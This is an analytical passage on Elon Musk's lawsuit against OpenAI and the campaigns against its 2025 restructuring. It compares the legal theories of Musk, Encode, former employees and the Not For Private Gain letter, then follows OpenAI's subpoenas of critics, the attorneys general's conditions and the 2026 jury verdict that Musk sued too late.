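Jones (2025), in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change*, wrote that Musk's argument centered on a breach of contract. That fairly described his first lawsuit, in state court, but his federal case was broader and kept changing. Musk, Zilis and xAI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) had 26 counts, and Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) had 21. In October 2025 Musk chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead of implied contract. By the trial in April 2026, only the claims for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust remained, as Fortune (2026) reported.

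Three of the 26 counts in Musk's lawsuit were quite close to the open letter's case. In them, Musk and Zilis sued on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. over breaches of duty to the charity, which did not require any promise to Musk. The judge dismissed these counts for lack of standing, leaving Musk with claims about his own rights.

The remedies also differed. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), he relied on a California statute that lets a plaintiff with standing ask a court to correct a breach of charitable trust. The former employees mainly asked the judge not to dismiss his case. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) summarised their argument as one about OpenAI's founding mission, its Charter and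 the people who had joined or supported it because of them.

| | Musk's lawsuit | Encode brief | Employees' brief | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose rights were at stake** | Musk's, as a donor | The public's | Those of staff, donors and others who relied on OpenAI's commitments, as well as the public's | The public's, as the charity's beneficiary |
| **Source of the duty** | Promises to Musk and the terms of his gifts | Charity law and the Charter | The founding mission and the Charter | The articles of incorporation and charity law |
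| **Main evidence** | Private emails, records of donations and, later, Brockman's notes | OpenAI's public statements, an Altman text message and polls | What former staff remembered leaders telling them | The articles, public statements, court filings and news reports |
| **Who should act** | A federal court | The same court | The same court | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| **Remedy** | Block or unwind the restructuring and recover the defendants' gains | Block the restructuring until trial | Let Musk's claims proceed | Stop the restructuring, keep the safeguards and strengthen the board |

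### If Musk had no enforceable agreement

A court could realistically have found that Musk gave his money unconditionally and that the emails created neither a contract nor a trust. On 30 April 2026, Musk acknowledged in court that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

Musk's lawsuit would mostly fail if his donations came with no binding condition or agreement. A trust does not require a formal contract, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Musk's condition could be as simple as OpenAI staying nonprofit and open source. But a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so he needed to have attached some condition. His unjust enrichment claim also depended on an implied agreement. The fraud claim could have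 survived, because lying to a donor can be fraud even when the promise is unenforceable. In November 2017 Brockman wrote privately that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". But fraud was no longer one of Musk's claims by the time of the trial.

The Encode brief's argument does not depend on Musk's claims, but it could not secure an injunction without them. The directors' duties to the charity come from Delaware law, whatever anyone promised Musk. But Encode was supporting his motion, and a judge cannot grant an injunction on the public interest alone. When Gonzalez Rogers discussed that interest in March 2025, she first had to assume that the trust Musk alleged existed.

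The employees' brief would be in a similar position. Altman's statements to staff would remain relevant to whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, but they could not save Musk's claims, and the employees had brought none of their own. NBC San Diego reported that the employees wrote that the restructuring would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". They seem to have meant trust in the everyday sense.

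The open letter's argument did not depend on Musk's donations to OpenAI. The signatories relied on a duty to the public in OpenAI's articles, and they addressed Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings, who already had standing to enforce it. They still had to convince both officials that the restructuring threatened the charity's purpose, and they could not force either of them to act. Musk could take OpenAI to trial without the attorneys general, but only if he could show that the promises had been made to him.

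## Independence from Musk, from April 2025 to the 2026 verdict

### Who denied a link to Musk?

The open letter does not deny a connection to Musk. Individual campaigners denied one, and the letter's organisers did so a month later.

Encode's declaration in December 2024 was narrower, covering who had written and paid for its brief but not who Encode's donors were. Federal appeals courts require such a declaration with most amicus briefs, so it doesn't suggest that Encode was especially worried about Musk.

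In April 2025, Todor Markov wrote on X that the former employees' brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest", The Decoder reported. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the employees were asking the judge to let Musk's claims proceed. Markov seems to have been talking about their motive, which was to keep the nonprofit in control.

In May 2025 the organisers of the open letter told Obsolete that none of their signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that "we have received no funding from OpenAI competitors, including Elon Musk". The former employees' group did include someone who worked for a competitor, Markov of Anthropic, but he had not signed the open letter.

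The organisers also called themselves independent of the other groups opposing the restructuring. That claim is harder to accept as stated, because Whitmer and Gandhi both had close ties to Encode, which had supported part of Musk's injunction motion. It is plausible if the organisers meant that no other group directed or paid for their work. These overlaps connect the campaigners to each other rather than to Musk.

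In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied that Musk had any involvement with Encode, writing, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, reproduces Calvin's statement in full.

### Reasons for keeping a distance

The campaigners gave two reasons for these denials. Markov wanted people to see the brief as a defence of the public interest. Calvin and the letter's organisers were responding to OpenAI, which they thought was using Musk to discredit them.

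Other likely reasons have to be inferred from their situation. The most obvious is that Musk owned xAI, which stood to gain from anything that slowed OpenAI down. He had also tried to buy OpenAI. On 3 February 2025 he texted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asking if he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", according to court exhibits described by Fortune (2026). A week later Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent and that OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer.

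The campaigners would have found Musk's bid awkward to defend. Encode and the open letter's signatories thought no payment could make up for the charity losing control of AGI, and that objection applies at least as strongly to a sale to Musk as to OpenAI's own plan.

The signatories also had a legal reason to keep their case separate. If Bonta and Jennings had seen the letter as an extension of Musk's lawsuit, they could have left the matter to the court, where he might lose for reasons unrelated to the public interest.

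Politics may have mattered too. Both attorneys general were Democrats, and Musk was then working for President Trump as the public face of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project.

### OpenAI's case against Musk and its critics

On 9 April 2025, two days before the former employees asked to file their brief, OpenAI (2025) responded to Musk's lawsuit with counterclaims. It alleged that he had tried "nonstop" to slow its business for his own benefit, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said his methods included misleading attacks in the media and a "sham bid" intended to make it harder for the company to raise money.

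Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims on 12 August, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported. In the same order she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, including two for racketeering. The ruling on the counterclaims was a success for OpenAI, but they had only passed the same test as many of Musk's claims had in May.

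OpenAI then looked for evidence that the bid was a sham. Musk's side said there were few documents because most of the discussions had been oral, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that this made it more important to question the bidders under oath (Malay Mail, 2025). On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes, ruled that further inquiries into the bid and Meta's role would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

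In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI brought critics other than Musk into the argument. It was replying to a petition from San Francisco Foundation's coalition of nonprofits, not to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI wrote that its most powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI to advance their own commercial interests". It named Musk as one of them and added that the coalition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall".

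Musk and the coalition both accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, although they used the term in different senses. Two groups can easily find the same argument in the same founding documents without coordinating, and a legal argument doesn't become weaker because a competitor would benefit if it succeeded.

OpenAI had a stronger argument about the effects of a delay. It told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual structure, and that the investments it secured were conditional on changing that structure soon. Musk's xAI, meanwhile, had raised more than $12 billion. A successful campaign could therefore have helped Musk commercially, however sincere the campaigners were.

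In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI also described the former employees' brief as supporting Musk's litigation. But it then quoted the brief approvingly to show that the 2019 structure had been a "fundamental safeguard" of OpenAI's charitable purpose.

OpenAI was friendlier in private, emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals", according to Obsolete. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the email to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

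### The August letter and the subpoenas

On 4 August 2025 Not For Private Gain published another open letter, this time addressed to OpenAI. The campaign organised it with the nonprofit coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Encode (2025) announced that more than 100 people and organisations had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and nine former OpenAI staff. The signatories asked seven questions about the revised plan, including whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest.

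Later that month, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and in a lawsuit it can go to people who aren't parties to the case. The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received subpoenas too. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests it had made to Encode, which thezvi transcribed. OpenAI wanted:

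- documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, any donations from him, and any coordination with him, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit to which Musk had donated
- the name of every funder of Encode, with dates and amounts
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at companies developing the most advanced AI
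- documents about any involvement by Musk in the August letter
- documents about the February bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI

Kwon said that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and wanted to know if Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called the subpoena routine and said that requests for "all" documents were standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down.

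That is a fair description of how American litigation often works. Asking Encode about Musk was reasonable, because Encode had joined the case voluntarily and a secret link to the plaintiff would have been relevant. Most of the requests mentioned Musk, Meta or the bid, but the demands for every document on SB 53 and on OpenAI's governance went far beyond any link to Musk. Encode had three full-time employees, and the California legislature was still debating SB 53.

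OpenAI had less reason to subpoena the Midas Project. Johnston wrote that neither he nor his organisation had been involved in the lawsuit, and that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said OpenAI in practice wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon later responded that the Midas Project had run a campaign "backing" Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about its funding and any coordination.

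Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had waited until Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 before describing the subpoena in full because he didn't want the dispute to distract from the bill. Some people at OpenAI were also uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", although he thought that Musk was "certainly out to get us".

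Encode refused to hand over any documents. Kwon said Encode's lawyer replied in some cases that it had none and in others declined to answer. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, and by October Kwon was saying the period for gathering evidence had closed. The magistrate judge's August ruling was about the bid, so it doesn't settle whether the demands on the nonprofits were lawful.

This produced no good evidence of Musk funding. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said its critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder. OpenAI also suspected a connection between Musk and CANI, another group critical of the company, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

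Encode did not give OpenAI a full list of its donors, so its denial still rests largely on its own word. Calvin specifically denied funding from Musk, although Kwon had asked about competitors in general. The open letter's organisers had ruled out funding from any competitor. Kwon, however, gave only reasons for suspicion, not evidence of a payment. A much simpler explanation for Encode's brief was that an AI safety group opposed a plan it thought would make AI less safe.

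### The attorneys general and the revised plan

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Four days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had allowed much of Musk's case to proceed. In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI attributed the decision to consultation with civic leaders and discussions with the two attorneys general. That account is believable because Bonta and Jennings could go to court themselves to stop the restructuring, though OpenAI also had an obvious reason not to credit Musk.

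Under the revised plan, the for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. Only the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for a sale of the company or a change to the mission.

This was a substantial concession compared with the December plan, but Not For Private Gain didn't think it was enough. In a follow-up letter later in May, the group found that five of the six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would disappear. Whitmer told Obsolete that he was glad the nonprofit could hire and fire directors, but called this "a far cry from the direct control" it already had.

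The main problem was that those directors, as directors of a PBC, would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The group suggested writing a duty to prioritise the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. SoftBank, which could withdraw $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, seemed untroubled by the new plan. Its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". That was presumably good for OpenAI's fundraising, but it also gave critics a reason to doubt how much OpenAI had given up.

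Bonta and Jennings allowed the restructuring to go ahead on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI had accepted a set of conditions. Those that Delaware announced included the following:

- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit keeps its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model.
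- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not also sit on the PBC's board.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is close to what Not For Private Gain had proposed in May, but it covers only safety and security. Directors can still consider shareholders' returns in other decisions, such as whether to charge more for a product or make it more widely available. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and in exchange the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion.

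The foundation's power to remove the company's directors is much less useful when the two boards overlap, because the foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves. Months after the restructuring, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

### The trial and verdict

Musk's case continued after the attorneys general finished their reviews. He wanted the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, reverse the October restructuring, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor of xAI. The trial opened with jury selection on 27 April 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), the nine jurors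 would decide, among other things, whether Musk had brought each claim in time.

Two people who had signed the campaigners' documents testified for Musk. Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, one of the twelve former employees behind the rejected brief, did so on 7 May. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she worked there, and that in late 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

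The judge had refused the employees' brief partly because it contained factual assertions. Campbell's testimony was a better way to put such facts before the court, since OpenAI's side could question her. Musk's lawyers called her, but that doesn't show she supported his wider aims.

Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the August 2025 letter, testified on 4 May 2026 as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. His warnings about the technology did not answer the central legal question, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). Russell's connection to Musk is closer than Campbell's, since an expert witness agrees to work with one side and is usually paid. But his work on the trial is poor evidence that Musk was behind a letter that more than 100 people and groups had signed the year before.

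Natasha McCauley, who left the nonprofit's board after Altman's return in November 2023, also gave evidence relevant to the campaigners' concerns. She testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If those doubts were justified, the board's formal powers were not enough to control the company, because the directors also needed accurate information. Both the old structure and the new one have this problem.

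David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on nonprofits, testified that the charity had given up significant value in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the charity's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. The signatories of the open letter had objected to selling control at any price, an objection this argument over price did not address.

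On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about and supported plans for a for-profit company, but sued only after the legal deadline, when OpenAI was becoming a serious competitor to xAI. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, valued the case at $150 billion.

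The jury decided the case on the deadline, so it did not settle whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The verdict also has little bearing on the open letter, which did not rely on his donations. If the jury had found for Musk on the trust, the campaigners could have cited its findings about what OpenAI's leaders had promised.

Musk wrote on social media that he planned to appeal. He would first have to overcome the finding that he sued too late, so another amicus brief on the merits of nonprofit control probably wouldn't help him much. Separately, his AI company, now called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple in September 2026 over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone but was still pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI in Texas, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.
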